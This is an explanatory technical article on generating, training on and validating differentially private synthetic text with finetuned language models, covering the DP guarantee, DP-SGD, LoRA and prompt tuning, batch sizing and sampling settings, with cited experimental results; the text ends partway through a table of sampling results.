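# Differentially private synthetic text from language models: how to generate it, train on it and validate it

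## What is the generate-then-train pipeline, and what does it promise?

Differentially private synthetic text is artificial text that imitates a sensitive collection of documents. To make it, an organisation trains a language model on the collection and has the model generate new documents. Differential privacy (DP), which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, sets a mathematical limit on how much any one original document can affect the outcome. Other people can then study the artificial documents, or train software on them, without seeing the real ones.

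Suppose a hospital has 100,000 discharge notes and wants a university group to build a program that flags bad drug reactions in such notes, but it cannot send the notes out. Deleting the names would not be enough. *Differentially Private Language Models for Secure Data Sharing* (Mattern, Jin and colleagues, 2022) lists attacks that re-identified people from film ratings, location traces and text. *Harnessing large-language models to generate private synthetic text* (Kurakin, Ponomareva and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar case as its motivating example and proposes keeping the real data and sending an artificial collection that resembles it.

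A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Pretraining is its first and by far its longest round of training, on a mass of public text. Finetuning is a shorter second round on particular material, here the hospital's notes. Sampling from the model means drawing a next token at random according to these probabilities, appending it, and repeating until the note is complete. The finetuned model that produces the artificial notes is called the generator. A classifier is a model that sorts texts into fixed categories, such as "reaction" and "no reaction", and the one the university trains on the artificial notes is called the downstream classifier.

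Artificial notes can still expose real patients, because generative models memorise parts of their training data. A generator that has seen one note about a rare disease in a named village may produce a near-copy of it. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a long survey of the field, calls the belief that synthetic data is inherently private "a common and dangerous misconception". Melamud and Shivade (2019) worked on the hospital's problem in *Towards Automatic Generation of Shareable Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Neural Language Models*, but according to Kurakin and colleagues, they relied on heuristic rules and could show privacy only by experiment. An experiment covers only the attacks someone thought to try, whereas DP gives a bound that holds against every attack, including ones not yet invented.

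### The guarantee in numbers

Let A be a procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one contains a single extra record. A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

In the hospital's case, A is the finetuning, its output is the generator, and D and D′ are the notes with and without one particular note. The bound also holds with D and D′ swapped. Smaller values of ε (epsilon) and δ (delta) mean stronger protection, and ε = ∞ means no protection.

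If we ignore δ, ε limits how confident an attacker can become that a certain note was in the data. By Bayes' rule, the attacker's odds after seeing the output are the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio of the two probabilities above, and DP caps that ratio at e^ε. An attacker who starts at 50% (even odds) can therefore end no higher than e^ε / (1 + e^ε). The same rule gives the ceiling for an attacker who starts at 1%.

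| ε | Largest factor on the odds (e^ε) | Ceiling, starting from 50% | Ceiling, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20 | 95% | 17% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% | 99.6% |

At ε = 1 the attacker learns rather little. At ε = 10 the theorem by itself rules out almost nothing, yet Ponomareva and colleagues call values below ten reasonable and values under one strong. In *Synthetic Text Generation with Differential Privacy* (2022), Yue, Inan and colleagues chose ε = 4 and noted that a release of US population data had used 13.64. These values are usually defended on the grounds that the bound applies to a worst-case attacker, who may already hold every other record in the dataset and has a great deal of computing power, while real attackers usually know much less. That defence is sensible, but it depends on a judgement about attackers as well as on the theorem.

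The other parameter, δ, allows for a small probability that the ε bound fails. It has to be very small because a procedure that published each record in full with probability δ, and otherwise published nothing, would satisfy the definition with ε = 0. With 100,000 notes and δ = 1/100,000, that procedure would on average expose one patient's complete note. Practitioners therefore set δ below 1/N, where N is the number of records. Ponomareva and colleagues mention 1/N^1.1 as one possible value, which is about three in a million for the hospital.

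The definition also leaves open what counts as "one record". This choice, the unit of privacy, matters as much as ε. Kurakin and colleagues protect one text of up to 512 tokens, in effect one full review. Suppose the hospital likewise protects single notes at ε = 1, and one patient has ten of them. The guarantee for her ten notes together weakens to ε = 10, and the attacker's ceiling rises from 73% to 99.995%. The true leakage may be smaller, but the theorem guarantees nothing stronger. The hospital can avoid this by treating everything about one patient as a single record. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend units of at least this size where possible. They give the example of a customer who mentions the same bank account number in several chats with a banking assistant. A guarantee for single chats may not stop a model from memorising the number.

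The drawback of larger units is that there are fewer of them. According to the survey, private finetuning of a large language model typically requires tens of thousands of units or more. A big hospital may well have that many patients, but a consortium that wanted to protect each member hospital as one unit would need that many hospitals.

### Why one private step is enough

Only the finetuning has to be private. The later steps keep its guarantee because anything computed from a DP output, without using the private data again, is DP with the same ε and δ. This property is called post-processing.

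Let F be any such further computation, and let T be any set of its possible results. F's result falls in T exactly when A's output falls in S, the set of outputs that F maps into T. The definition already covers every S, so the same bound holds for F's result. If F is itself random, the argument applies to each outcome of its randomness, and averaging over those outcomes preserves the bound. Sampling notes from the generator, publishing those notes and training a classifier on them are all computations of this kind.

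### The four steps

Kurakin and colleagues start with a sensitive dataset split into training, validation and test sets. The hospital would apply their workflow as follows.

1. The hospital takes a publicly pretrained language model and privately finetunes it on the real training notes. The standard method is DP-SGD, which limits the influence of each example on each update of the model and adds random noise. The hospital uses the real validation notes to choose the settings of this finetuning.
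2. It samples the generator twice, independently, to produce a synthetic training set and a synthetic validation set.
3. The university trains a classifier on the synthetic training set by ordinary, non-private methods. It chooses the classifier's settings, such as the learning rate, by the score on the synthetic validation set.
4. The hospital scores the finished classifier on the real test set.

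The synthetic notes need labels before they can be used to train a classifier. During finetuning, Kurakin and colleagues start each text with a short prefix that names the task and the text's label. After finetuning, they prompt the generator with a prefix containing the label they want, and that becomes the label of the synthetic text it produces.

The university never handles a real note. The last step must happen inside the hospital, because only the hospital may look at the test notes. Mattern and colleagues imagine a similar arrangement, in which a company gives consultants a "toy" dataset made from its customers' emails. The consultants work out how best to solve the task on the toy data, and the company runs the resulting model on the real emails.

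The pipeline promises privacy and useful synthetic notes. The privacy promise is a theorem, which holds if the hospital implements the training correctly and the notes were not already in the model's pretraining data. No theorem guarantees that the synthetic notes will be useful, because DP does not require a generator to learn anything. A generator that ignored the hospital's notes would be perfectly private, with ε = 0, and might still write plausible medical prose from its pretraining. The hospital therefore has to measure usefulness, which it does in the fourth step.

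### Why release data and not a model

The hospital could instead train the classifier directly on the real notes with DP-SGD and release only the classifier. This approach, DP training on real data, is the pipeline's main rival and in principle the easier problem. Kurakin and colleagues explain that DP synthetic data has to make every model trained on it private, whereas DP training has to protect just one. Even so, in their experiments classifiers trained on synthetic data often matched or beat those trained privately on real data. From the privacy requirements alone, they would expect the synthetic route to do at most as well, but the pretrained generator brings in an enormous amount of public text.

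The stronger argument for releasing data is that it can be reused. Each time the hospital trains a model on the real notes with DP, it uses up more of its privacy budget. On the simplest accounting the ε values add up, so ten classifiers at ε = 1 each come to ε = 10 in total. Finer accounting gives a lower total, but it still grows with each model. Trying out different learning rates on the real notes also adds to the total, since each trial reads the notes again. With synthetic data, the hospital uses its privacy budget only once, for the finetuning. Yue and colleagues stress that anyone can then build an unlimited number of models from the synthetic data with no further privacy loss.

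People can also read synthetic notes. Someone debugging a classifier usually wants to look at the examples it gets wrong, or to filter or hand-label the training data, which they can't do with sensitive records. The university can also keep its existing data-processing pipeline. *ACTG-ARL* (Hu, McKenna and colleagues, 2026) lists this as an advantage of DP synthetic text over private training, which requires special software and much more computing.

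Releasing only the synthetic text can also improve security. Attackers have extracted training data from language models by querying them, but if the hospital releases the text and then erases the generator, there is no model left to query. Ponomareva and colleagues therefore describe the data as a strictly smaller attack surface than the generator. Yue and colleagues add that under some policies, such as those on the right to be forgotten, an organisation may be able to keep synthetic text for longer than the originals. The value of ε alone doesn't determine whether a particular policy allows this.

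### Origins and use

At a workshop in 2019, Bommasani, Wu and Schofield suggested finetuning GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on private text under DP. According to Kurakin and colleagues, the proposal was to protect single words, and the three did not implement it. Three groups implemented the idea in 2022. Yue and colleagues, several of them at Microsoft, finetuned three sizes of GPT-2 on 1.9 million Yelp reviews and then tried the method on internal customer feedback. Mattern and colleagues worked with film and product reviews, and added a training penalty for text that would fit the wrong label. Putta and colleagues used a smaller relative of GPT-2 with an extra component to tell the labels apart, and reported a large drop in accuracy for classifiers trained on the synthetic text.

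In 2023, Kurakin and colleagues at Google showed that a standard training objective worked without such additions. They also found that training a small number of added parameters worked better under DP than updating the whole model. They removed from their model's pretraining data every long passage that also occurred in the datasets treated as private, which none of the earlier work had done.

*Protecting users with differentially private synthetic training data* (Kurakin and Ponomareva, 2024) describes how Google used the method to train a classifier that checks the output of a language model on mobile phones for inappropriate content. Examples of unsafe content are highly sensitive, so Google generated a DP synthetic version of them and trained the classifier on that. The developers could then filter, augment and mix the training data by hand. This case illustrates well why one would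 want data and not just a model, but it is weak evidence because the post does not state the ε, the unit of privacy or the accuracy of the deployed classifier.

Most of the deployments that companies described in 2025 and 2026 use methods related to the pipeline. For Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, Xu and Zhang (2025) report in *Synthetic and federated* that language models trained on public data write the synthetic text. Small models trained on users' typing under DP then help identify the text that resembles real typing, which gets more weight in training. Apple also starts with synthetic emails. It sends numerical summaries of them to opted-in users' devices, and each device reports, with noise, which summary is closest to a sample of recent real emails. Neither company finetunes the generator on private text.

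Other products generate tables instead of text. NVIDIA's Safe Synthesizer, documented in *Data Synthesis*, finetunes a language model on a customer's tabular data and generates new records. DP is optional, and without it the records have no mathematical privacy guarantee. *DPSynth* (Pravilov, 2026) presents Google's production library for DP synthetic tables, which uses statistical methods. Google also still trains models directly on users' data. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) describes a new system, already in production, that trains Gboard's models this way under DP, inside secure hardware whose permitted programs outsiders can inspect.

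Ponomareva and colleagues concede that adoption "is not yet wide" and that the field remains contentious even among experts. They cite a 2024 interview study of researchers and data scientists in economics, medicine and public policy, who liked the prospect of broader data access but feared that the noise would lead people to wrong conclusions. One of the study's recommendations was to validate DP synthetic data against real uses.

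## How is the text generator finetuned with differential privacy?

Finetuning is the only step of the pipeline in which a model learns from the private records, so the noise is added here. Kurakin and colleagues, for example, treat the public IMDB dataset as private. It contains film reviews labelled positive or negative, and they use 22,500 of them for finetuning. Their generator has 8 billion weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. In one set of runs, they train it on the full set of 22,500 reviews ten times in batches of 1,024, which takes about 220 weight updates.

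### One update of the weights

Ordinary training scores the model on a batch of texts with a loss, a number that is high when the model predicts badly. It then computes the gradient of the loss, which has one entry per weight and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a little the other way. One unusual review can have a very long gradient and drag the weights towards itself. DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent, limits that pull and then hides what remains of it under noise. Dadsetan and Rudzicz (2025), in *Re-examining low-rank adaptation for private LLM fine-tuning*, set out one update in roughly these steps:

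1. Draw a random batch. Each of the N reviews enters it independently with probability q = B/N, where B is the average batch size. For IMDB, q is 1,024/22,500, or about 4.6%.
2. Compute the gradient gᵢ of each review in the batch separately.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C, the clipping norm. A gradient shorter than C stays as it is, and a longer one keeps its direction but shrinks to length C.
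4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every entry of the sum. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
5. Divide by B and update the weights with the result.

With θ for the weights and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the move, this is

clip(gᵢ) = gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖)

g̃ = (1/B) · [ Σ clip(gᵢ) + w ], where w ~ N(0, σ²C² I)

θ ← θ − η · g̃

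Suppose C = 1 and one review has a gradient of length 5, which clipping shortens to 1. The review can then change the sum of gradients by at most 1, whatever it contains, while the noise in every direction has a standard deviation of σ. Doubling C would double both the review's largest possible effect and the noise, so privacy depends on σ and not on C.

A review of 512 tokens gives the model 512 predictions to learn from. Kurakin and colleagues clip the combined gradient of these predictions, so their guarantee covers the whole review rather than a single word. The last line of the formula can also use a more elaborate update rule, such as Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. This doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, because Adam uses only the noisy gradient and so counts as post-processing.

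Computing a separate gradient for each review is difficult in practice because the gradients take up so much memory. For 8 billion weights, one gradient takes up 32 gigabytes at four bytes per entry, and a batch needs 1,024 of them. *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (Li, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) introduces "ghost clipping", which avoids storing these gradients. Clipping requires only the length of each gradient, which ghost clipping calculates from quantities that training already produces. A second pass then scales each review's loss by its own clipping factor and computes the sum of the clipped gradients directly. Memory use is almost the same as in ordinary training, but each batch requires one additional pass.

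### From noise to ε

The privacy guarantee holds even against someone who sees every noisy gradient of the run and wants to know whether a particular review was in the data, so the intermediate versions of the generator are as safe to publish as the final one. In any one update, the review shifts the sum by at most C if it is in the batch, and otherwise not at all. Measured in units of C, the observer has to distinguish a bell curve with standard deviation σ centred on 0 from a mixture of two such curves, one centred on 0 with weight 95.4% and the other centred on 1 with weight 4.6%. A single update reveals very little, but the evidence accumulates over the 220 updates.

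A privacy accountant is a program that adds up this evidence. It takes σ, the sampling rate q, the number of updates T and δ, and returns ε. In practice people use it in reverse, by fixing ε and searching for the smallest σ that achieves it. The exact calculation is complicated, but a well-known approximation (the central limit theorem for Gaussian DP) fits on one line:

μ = q · √( T · (e^(1/σ²) − 1) )

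The whole run then leaks about as much as a single draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 whose mean the review can shift by μ. A standard formula converts μ and δ into ε. For the IMDB run with ε = 1 and δ = 1/22,500, μ must be about 0.295, which requires σ ≈ 2.4. For ε = 3, σ can fall to about 1.1. μ grows in proportion to the sampling rate but only with the square root of the number of updates, so training four times as long doubles it.

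Privacy accounting methods differ in how tightly they bound ε. For one run reported by Li and colleagues, Rényi DP gives ε = 3, a more exact numerical method gives 2.75, and the one-line approximation, which tends to underestimate ε slightly, gives 2.52. Kurakin and colleagues used Rényi DP and do not state their σ, but it was probably somewhat above 2.4. Their ε covers a single training run, not the trial runs used to choose its settings, and assumes that batches were drawn independently.

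### Which words should count in the loss?

Each training text begins with its label prefix, such as "[imdb] [negative]", and the generator has to learn to follow it. Let the tokens z₁ to zₖ be the prefix and zₖ₊₁ to zₙ the review. The loss for this text is

L = − Σᵢ wᵢ · log P(zᵢ | z₁ … zᵢ₋₁)

where i runs from 1 to n. The ordinary next-token loss sets every weight wᵢ to 1, so the model also learns to predict the prefix. The Prefix-LM loss, which Kurakin and colleagues recommend, sets wᵢ = 0 for the k prefix tokens. The model still reads the prefix when it predicts the review, but its predictions of the prefix itself no longer count.

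The generator doesn't need to learn to predict the prefix, because whoever samples from it will supply the prefix. Kurakin and colleagues argue that under DP, training on the prefix also makes the generator respond less well to prompts, because noise corrupts the part of the gradient that comes from the prefix. Clipping explains the harm more clearly, since DP-SGD adds the same noise to the summed gradients whatever the loss contains. Each review can contribute a gradient of length at most C, and predicting the prefix uses up part of that length. This part may well be large at the start of finetuning, because a pretrained model will give an invented tag like "[imdb]" a very low probability. Less is then left for learning from the review itself, including the connection between the word "negative" and complaints about the acting, while the noise stays the same.

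If the generated text is only weakly connected to its prefix, some synthetic training examples can have the wrong label. For example, the generator might write a positive review after a negative prefix, and that review would be labeled negative.

With their added penalty, Mattern and colleagues tackled the same problem. They keep the ordinary loss over prompt and review together, which they write as NLL (negative log-likelihood), and subtract the loss that the same review would have after a wrong prompt:

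L = NLL(p, x) − (λ/|W|) · Σ NLL(p′, x)

Here x is the review, p is the prompt with its true label, and the sum runs over the set W of prompts p′ with wrong labels. For a negative review, training makes the text more likely after the negative prompt and less likely after the positive one. They set λ to 0.2, so the penalty has a fifth of the weight of the main loss. Each wrong label requires another evaluation of the model, so for tasks with many labels they suggest drawing only a few wrong labels for each batch.

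Putta and colleagues added a discriminator. According to Kurakin and colleagues, it was meant to push the model's internal representations of positive and negative texts further apart.

Kurakin and colleagues believe that both additions compensate for a problem caused by the ordinary loss. This is plausible, but the evidence is limited, because they report that Prefix-LM usually did better than the ordinary loss under DP without giving figures. The practical reasons to use Prefix-LM are stronger. It needs no extra component or penalty weight, a single model handles any number of labels, and people already know roughly which settings work because the loss is standard.

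Text generation suits private finetuning with any of these variants because it continues the pretraining task. Li and colleagues found that matching the pretraining task helps classifiers too. When they recast sentiment classification as filling in a missing word, which is how their classifier had been pretrained, accuracy after private finetuning rose by 3 to 5% on one benchmark.

### Long reviews, short reviews and the clipping norm

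The loss of a 400-token review is a sum of 400 terms, so its gradient usually has a much larger norm than that of a 40-token review. No single clipping norm C suits both. If C is large enough for the long review's gradient to pass without being clipped, the short review's gradient is small compared with the noise, which grows with C.

Kurakin and colleagues therefore divide each review's loss by the number of tokens that count towards it. With this normalisation, a clipping norm of 1 or 3 usually works straight away. Without it, the right value can be in the thousands. On Yelp, a dataset of business reviews, finetuning reached an accuracy of about 0.29 without normalisation, using the best clipping norm of about 2,000, and 0.43 with normalisation and a clipping norm of 1.

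Most of this gain seems to come from easier tuning. After a thorough search over both clipping norm and learning rate on IMDB, classifiers trained on the synthetic reviews scored 86.4% with normalisation and 86.0% without it. Normalisation is still well worth using, because a thorough search takes more computing time and weakens the privacy guarantee.

### How many weights should be trained?

Full finetuning updates all 8 billion weights of the generator. Kurakin and colleagues tried two alternatives that freeze the pretrained model and train a small number of new weights.

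LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adds a correction to the model's weight matrices. For a frozen m × n matrix W, it trains an m × r matrix B and an r × n matrix A, where r is the rank, and the model uses W + BA. Some of this generator's matrices are 4,096 × 32,768, with 134 million entries each. At rank 8, B and A for such a matrix together have only 8 × (4,096 + 32,768) entries, or about 295,000. Across the whole model, rank 8 gives about 20 million trained weights.

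Prompt tuning is a more extreme method that leaves every matrix unchanged and trains only a few vectors, which are placed before the input as if they were extra words. Kurakin and colleagues give the number of trained weights as 20,480 in one place and 41,000 in another, which would be five or ten vectors at this model's width of 4,096.

They suggest that training fewer weights helps under DP because it lowers the total amount of noise. The arithmetic behind this is simple. DP-SGD adds independent noise of size σC/B to each entry of the averaged gradient, and a vector with d such entries has a length of about σC√d/B. With σ = 2.4, C = 1 and B = 1,024:

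| Method | Trained weights (d) | Length of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Full finetuning | 8 billion | 210 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 20 million | 10 |
| Prompt tuning | 20,480 to 41,000 | 0.3 to 0.5 |

The average of the clipped gradients can't be longer than C, which is 1 here, so the noise in full finetuning is at least 210 times as long as the signal. It is surprising that full finetuning works with this much noise.

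### Does the amount of noise explain the results?

Kurakin and colleagues offer the noise argument as a hypothesis, but their own results with LoRA are hard to reconcile with it. They varied the rank at ε = 1, with corrections in all layers, and trained two kinds of classifier on the resulting synthetic texts. One was BERT, a pretrained language model, and the other was a small convolutional network (CNN) trained from scratch. The scores are accuracies on real test texts from IMDB and from AGNews, a collection of news articles.

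| LoRA rank | IMDB, BERT | IMDB, CNN | AGNews, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.4% | 75.5% | 88.1% |
| 2 | 85.9% | 84.1% | 88.0% |
| 4 | 89.7% | 85.5% | 88.2% |
| 8 | 90.0% | 87.6% | 88.5% |
| 16 | 90.0% | 87.4% | 87.9% |
| 32 | 89.7% | 87.2% | 88.3% |
| 64 | 90.2% | 87.5% | 88.9% |

Raising the LoRA rank from 1 to 64 improves accuracy on IMDB by about 5 points with BERT and 12 with the CNN, and hardly changes it on AGNews, even though it multiplies the number of trained weights by 64 and the length of the noise by 8. LoRA at rank 8 also did better on IMDB than prompt tuning, which trains at least 480 times fewer weights and scored 88.1% with BERT. Updates with very few weights are evidently too limited to capture what the reviews are like, and this outweighs the benefit of their lower noise.

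Li and colleagues tested the same idea on other tasks and found evidence against it. They finetuned GPT-2 with 125 million weights to turn tables of facts about restaurants into sentences, and scored it with BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written text. At ε = 3, full finetuning scored 61.5. Prefix tuning, a relative of prompt tuning that trained about 10 million weights in their set-up, scored only 47.8, although without privacy it came within a point of full finetuning. LoRA trained only about 0.15 million weights but also did well, beating prefix tuning, so scores did not consistently rise or fall with the number of trained weights. Larger pretrained models also gave better private results than smaller ones, despite the extra noise.

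A possible reason is that most of the noise moves the weights in directions that barely change the model's predictions. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?*, found that the gradients in language model finetuning lie mostly in a small number of directions. DP-SGD spreads its noise evenly over all d directions. Suppose only 1,000 of the 8 billion directions matter much for the loss. Along those 1,000, the noise in the example has a length of about 0.07, which is small beside a signal of up to 1.

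Li, Liu and colleagues make this precise for convex losses, which have a single valley. The usual worst-case error of private training grows with √d. They prove a bound that grows with √k instead, plus a remainder that is small if the gradients have little length outside some k directions. If that length shrinks fast enough as k grows, the bound doesn't depend on d. A language model's loss isn't convex, so the result applies to finetuning only by analogy, and they present it as a possible explanation.

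Noise does slow training, though. Dadsetan and Rudzicz trained a classifier twice with identical clipping, once with noise and once without. In all four clipping settings, the noisy run had the higher loss at every checkpoint between steps 50 and 400, and the gap later narrowed. They caution that the difference remaining at the end may come partly from clipping. Slow progress is a problem for a dataset the size of IMDB because the example run ends after 220 updates, and each further update either weakens the privacy guarantee or requires more noise.

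They also found a partial remedy. The gradient of a weight matrix is itself a matrix, and without noise a few strong patterns account for most of it. Noise inflates these patterns and obscures the weak ones. Their method estimates the original pattern strengths and rescales the noisy gradient to match before the update. This is post-processing, so ε stays the same, and it takes less than 1% of the training time. The method sped up private LoRA training on models of up to 4 billion weights.

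### How much of LoRA's advantage is tuning?

Kurakin and colleagues report that LoRA improves on full finetuning by up to 11 percentage points. In their main comparison on IMDB at ε = 1, LoRA at rank 8 reaches 90.0%, compared with 79.1% for full finetuning. But their appendix includes a much better result for full finetuning.

| Generator training, ε = 1 | BERT | CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Full finetuning, main comparison | 79.1% | 64.7% |
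| Full finetuning, best learning rate in the appendix | 85.5% | 81.7% |
| Prompt tuning, main comparison | 88.1% | 85.4% |
| Prompt tuning, best learning rate in the appendix | 86.2% | 83.2% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The learning-rate results in the appendix are almost certainly from IMDB, although the dataset is not named. The prompt-tuning scores of 86.2% and 83.2% are close to the 86.4% and 83.2% in the normalisation experiment, which is explicitly on IMDB. Prompt tuning scored higher on Yelp, at 94.1% and 91.1%.

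LoRA's lead over full finetuning shrinks from 10.9 points to 4.5 with BERT, and from 22.9 to 5.9 with the CNN, when the comparison uses the better-tuned version of full finetuning. Prompt tuning's lead with BERT shrinks from 9.0 points to 0.7 when both scores come from the learning-rate experiment. The headline figure of 11 points for LoRA therefore depends as much on how well the baseline was tuned as on LoRA. Li and colleagues found a similar problem in an earlier paper that had reported poor results for private full finetuning. Its code had a bug in how it handled low-precision numbers, and once they fixed it, full finetuning did about as well as in their own experiments.

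Full finetuning seems more sensitive to the learning rate than prompt tuning. In the learning-rate experiment, it scored 85.5% at a rate of 0.003. At 0.001 it fell to 69.1%, and the CNN fell to 53.1%, barely better than guessing. At 0.01, training diverged. Prompt tuning did best at 0.001, and rates three times higher or lower reduced its score by less than 3 points with BERT. This is an advantage under DP because it shortens the search for a good learning rate.

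Prompt tuning with DP is sensitive to the starting values of the trained vectors. These vectors usually start as the embeddings (numerical representations) of real words, but Kurakin and colleagues found that small random numbers between −0.01 and 0.01 work far better under DP. With the Adafactor optimiser, the change raised BERT's score from 72.1% to 88.2% and the CNN's from 55.8% to 84.9%. With Adam, BERT's score rose from 74.6% to 85.5% and the CNN's from 50.2% to 82.4%. They suspect that noisy training can't recover from a bad start.

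The choice of layers matters less than the factors above. On IMDB with BERT, corrections in all layers at rank 8 gave 90.0%, compared with 89.7% for the attention layers alone and 86.1% for the remaining dense layers alone. On AGNews, correcting only the remaining dense layers was slightly better overall than the other options. Kurakin and colleagues recommend correcting all layers by default, with a rank between 8 and 32.

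LoRA also takes less time than full finetuning. On 128 Google TPU v3 cores, full finetuning took between 20 and 80 hours, LoRA between 3 hours and two days, and prompt tuning between 1.5 and 20 hours. LoRA at rank 8 is a sensible first choice for finetuning a generator, even if its advantage in accuracy may be closer to 5 points than to 11.

### Batch size and the size of the dataset

Li and colleagues show that the small batches and small learning rates usually used in non-private finetuning are a poor choice under DP. With a fixed number of passes through the data, their best private models used large batches and large learning rates together. With a fixed number of updates, larger batches almost always helped. Kurakin and colleagues also found that larger batches and longer training usually improved the synthetic data.

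Increasing the batch size B at first reduces the noise in the averaged gradient, σC/B. Larger batches contain each review more often, so σ has to increase, but it initially increases more slowly than B. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, call σ/B the noise-batch ratio and treat it as the best single guide to how well private training will go.

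Beyond a certain batch size, larger batches barely reduce the noise. For IMDB at ε = 1 and 220 updates, the one-line approximation gives a noise-batch ratio of about 0.0033 for batches of 256, 0.0023 for 1,024 and 0.0022 for 4,096. The last step takes four times the computing and reduces the ratio by only about 4%. McKenna and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that this turning point grows roughly as N√(ε/T), where N is the number of records and T the number of updates. That gives about 1,500 for IMDB. A hospital with 100,000 notes and the same ε and number of updates would get about 6,700, and could use the larger batches to reduce the noise by a factor of more than four. Private finetuning needs many records mainly because, beyond the turning point, only more data or a larger ε makes the gradient less noisy.

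The advice is to keep the clipping norm C small. The noise is proportional to C, so a value far above the typical gradient length adds noise without preserving more of the signal. Li and colleagues got their best models with a clipping norm so low that it shortened almost every gradient. McKenna and colleagues set it to 1.0 in all of their experiments and confirmed that this clipped most gradients. Once every gradient is longer than C, lowering C further shrinks the signal and the noise by the same factor, and a higher learning rate can compensate.

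### Larger models

Kurakin and colleagues found that moving from a generator with 1 billion weights to one with 8 billion considerably improved the downstream classifiers. They tuned the learning rate, clipping norm and batch size on the smaller model and used the same settings for the larger one. A generator with better pretraining, in both the amount and the choice of text, also produced better private synthetic data. Li and colleagues also found that larger models did better when they finetuned GPT-2. On a dialogue dataset at ε = 3, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, was 24.6 for the smallest version and 20.7 for the next size up.

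McKenna and colleagues appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They trained BERT models with 4.5 million to 778 million weights under many levels of noise, and fitted a function that predicts the loss from model size, number of updates and noise-batch ratio. They used this function to find the best way to use a given amount of computation. The best model under DP is typically at least ten times smaller than without it. With 10²² operations, for example, it has about 100 million weights, compared with about 10 billion in ordinary training. They estimate that training a model of 1 billion weights well would take data from about a billion people at ε ≈ 10.

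The two findings are compatible because McKenna and colleagues trained from scratch, so their models had to learn everything, including grammar, from noisy gradients. A finetuned generator has already learned grammar from public text without noise, and private training only has to adapt it to the style and content of the reviews. McKenna and colleagues leave finetuning to future work, so their formula is not a sound basis for choosing the size of a finetuned generator. Their results on the noise-batch ratio do hold for any model, because they follow from the privacy accounting alone. They also warn against fixing the model, batch size and number of updates while varying only ε, which is common in research papers. The best configuration changes with ε, so such comparisons can make private training look worse than it has to be.

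### Software

Few organisations should write DP-SGD themselves, because mistakes in it are hard to notice. *JAX-Privacy* (2026) explains that most programming errors in machine learning make training fail, but an error in the privacy mechanism often makes training go better. If the code fails to clip some of the gradients or adds too little noise, the loss falls smoothly and accuracy improves, and nothing in these results shows that the privacy guarantee no longer holds. The paper describes a library of tested components for private training, which works on single machines and large clusters and includes several newer alternatives to DP-SGD.

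## How are the synthetic training and validation sets sampled?

After finetuning, the hospital samples the generator twice, once for the synthetic training set and once for the synthetic validation set. Sampling is post-processing, so the number of notes doesn't affect ε. Some other methods leave the language model unchanged and add the privacy protection during generation. *SynBench* (2025), a benchmark of DP text generators, explains that these methods read the private data at every step, so their privacy loss grows with each token and they are impractical for large datasets.

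### One synthetic review

Kurakin and colleagues produce a synthetic IMDB review as follows:

1. Draw a label at random, for example "negative".
2. Build the prefix "[imdb] [negative]", in the same format as during finetuning.
3. Give the prefix to the generator and sample token by token until it ends the text or reaches the length limit.
4. Store the text without the prefix, together with the label "negative".

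The label is chosen before the text is generated, whereas in a real dataset someone reads a text and then labels it. The procedure doesn't check that the generated text fits its label.

For the validation set, the hospital repeats the procedure with fresh random draws. It needs texts the classifier hasn't seen to detect whether the classifier has memorised its training texts. If the hospital restarted the sampler with the same random seed, it would get the training set again, and a classifier that had memorised that set would score 100%. Drawing one large pool and splitting it at random works just as well if the hospital removes duplicates first. Either way, both sets come from the same generator and share its errors.

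### The mix of labels

The mix of labels hardly matters for IMDB, which has 11,256 training reviews of one class and 11,244 of the other. But the hospital's mix reveals something about its patients. Suppose 2,000 of its 100,000 notes describe a bad drug reaction. An attacker who knew the labels of all the other notes could work out the last one from the exact count. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that the label distribution may be private, but they use the exact one because protecting it would make little difference. So, strictly speaking, their ε of 4 doesn't cover the whole release.

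They are right that the counts use little of the privacy budget. Adding or removing one note changes one count by 1, so adding noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε₀ makes the counts DP at ε₀. With ε₀ = 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 14, which is negligible next to 2,000. The hospital can then finetune at ε = 0.9 and stay within a total of 1.

The university can avoid even this privacy loss by using a published rate of drug reactions, or a fixed mix such as half and half. An even mix gives the classifier more examples of the rare class, but the classifier will predict reactions far too often on real notes unless the university corrects for the true rate.

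### Temperature, truncation and best-of-N

At each step, the generator computes a score u for every token and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. For a token v, with the sum running over all tokens w in the vocabulary,

P(v) = exp(u_v / t) / Σ exp(u_w / t)

The number t is the temperature. At t = 1, the generator uses the probabilities it learned. Lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens, and higher ones make rare tokens more common. Top-k truncation samples only from the k most likely tokens. Best-of-N decoding generates N complete texts from the same prefix and keeps the one with the highest probability under the model.

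Kurakin and colleagues tried 45 combinations of these settings on IMDB with a prompt-tuned generator at ε = 1. The table gives the accuracy of the downstream classifiers without best-of-N.

| Temperature | BERT, all tokens | BERT, top 100 | CNN, all tokens | CNN, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 80.7% | 81.1% | 78.4% | 77.9% |
| 0.8 | 84.7% | 84.9% | 82.2% | 82.2% |
| 1.0 | 85.3% | 84.5% | 84.2% | 84.9% |
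| 1.2 | 87.1% | 85.8% | 77.4% | 84.4% |
| 1.4 | 84.1% | 86.5% | 60.0% | 83.3% |

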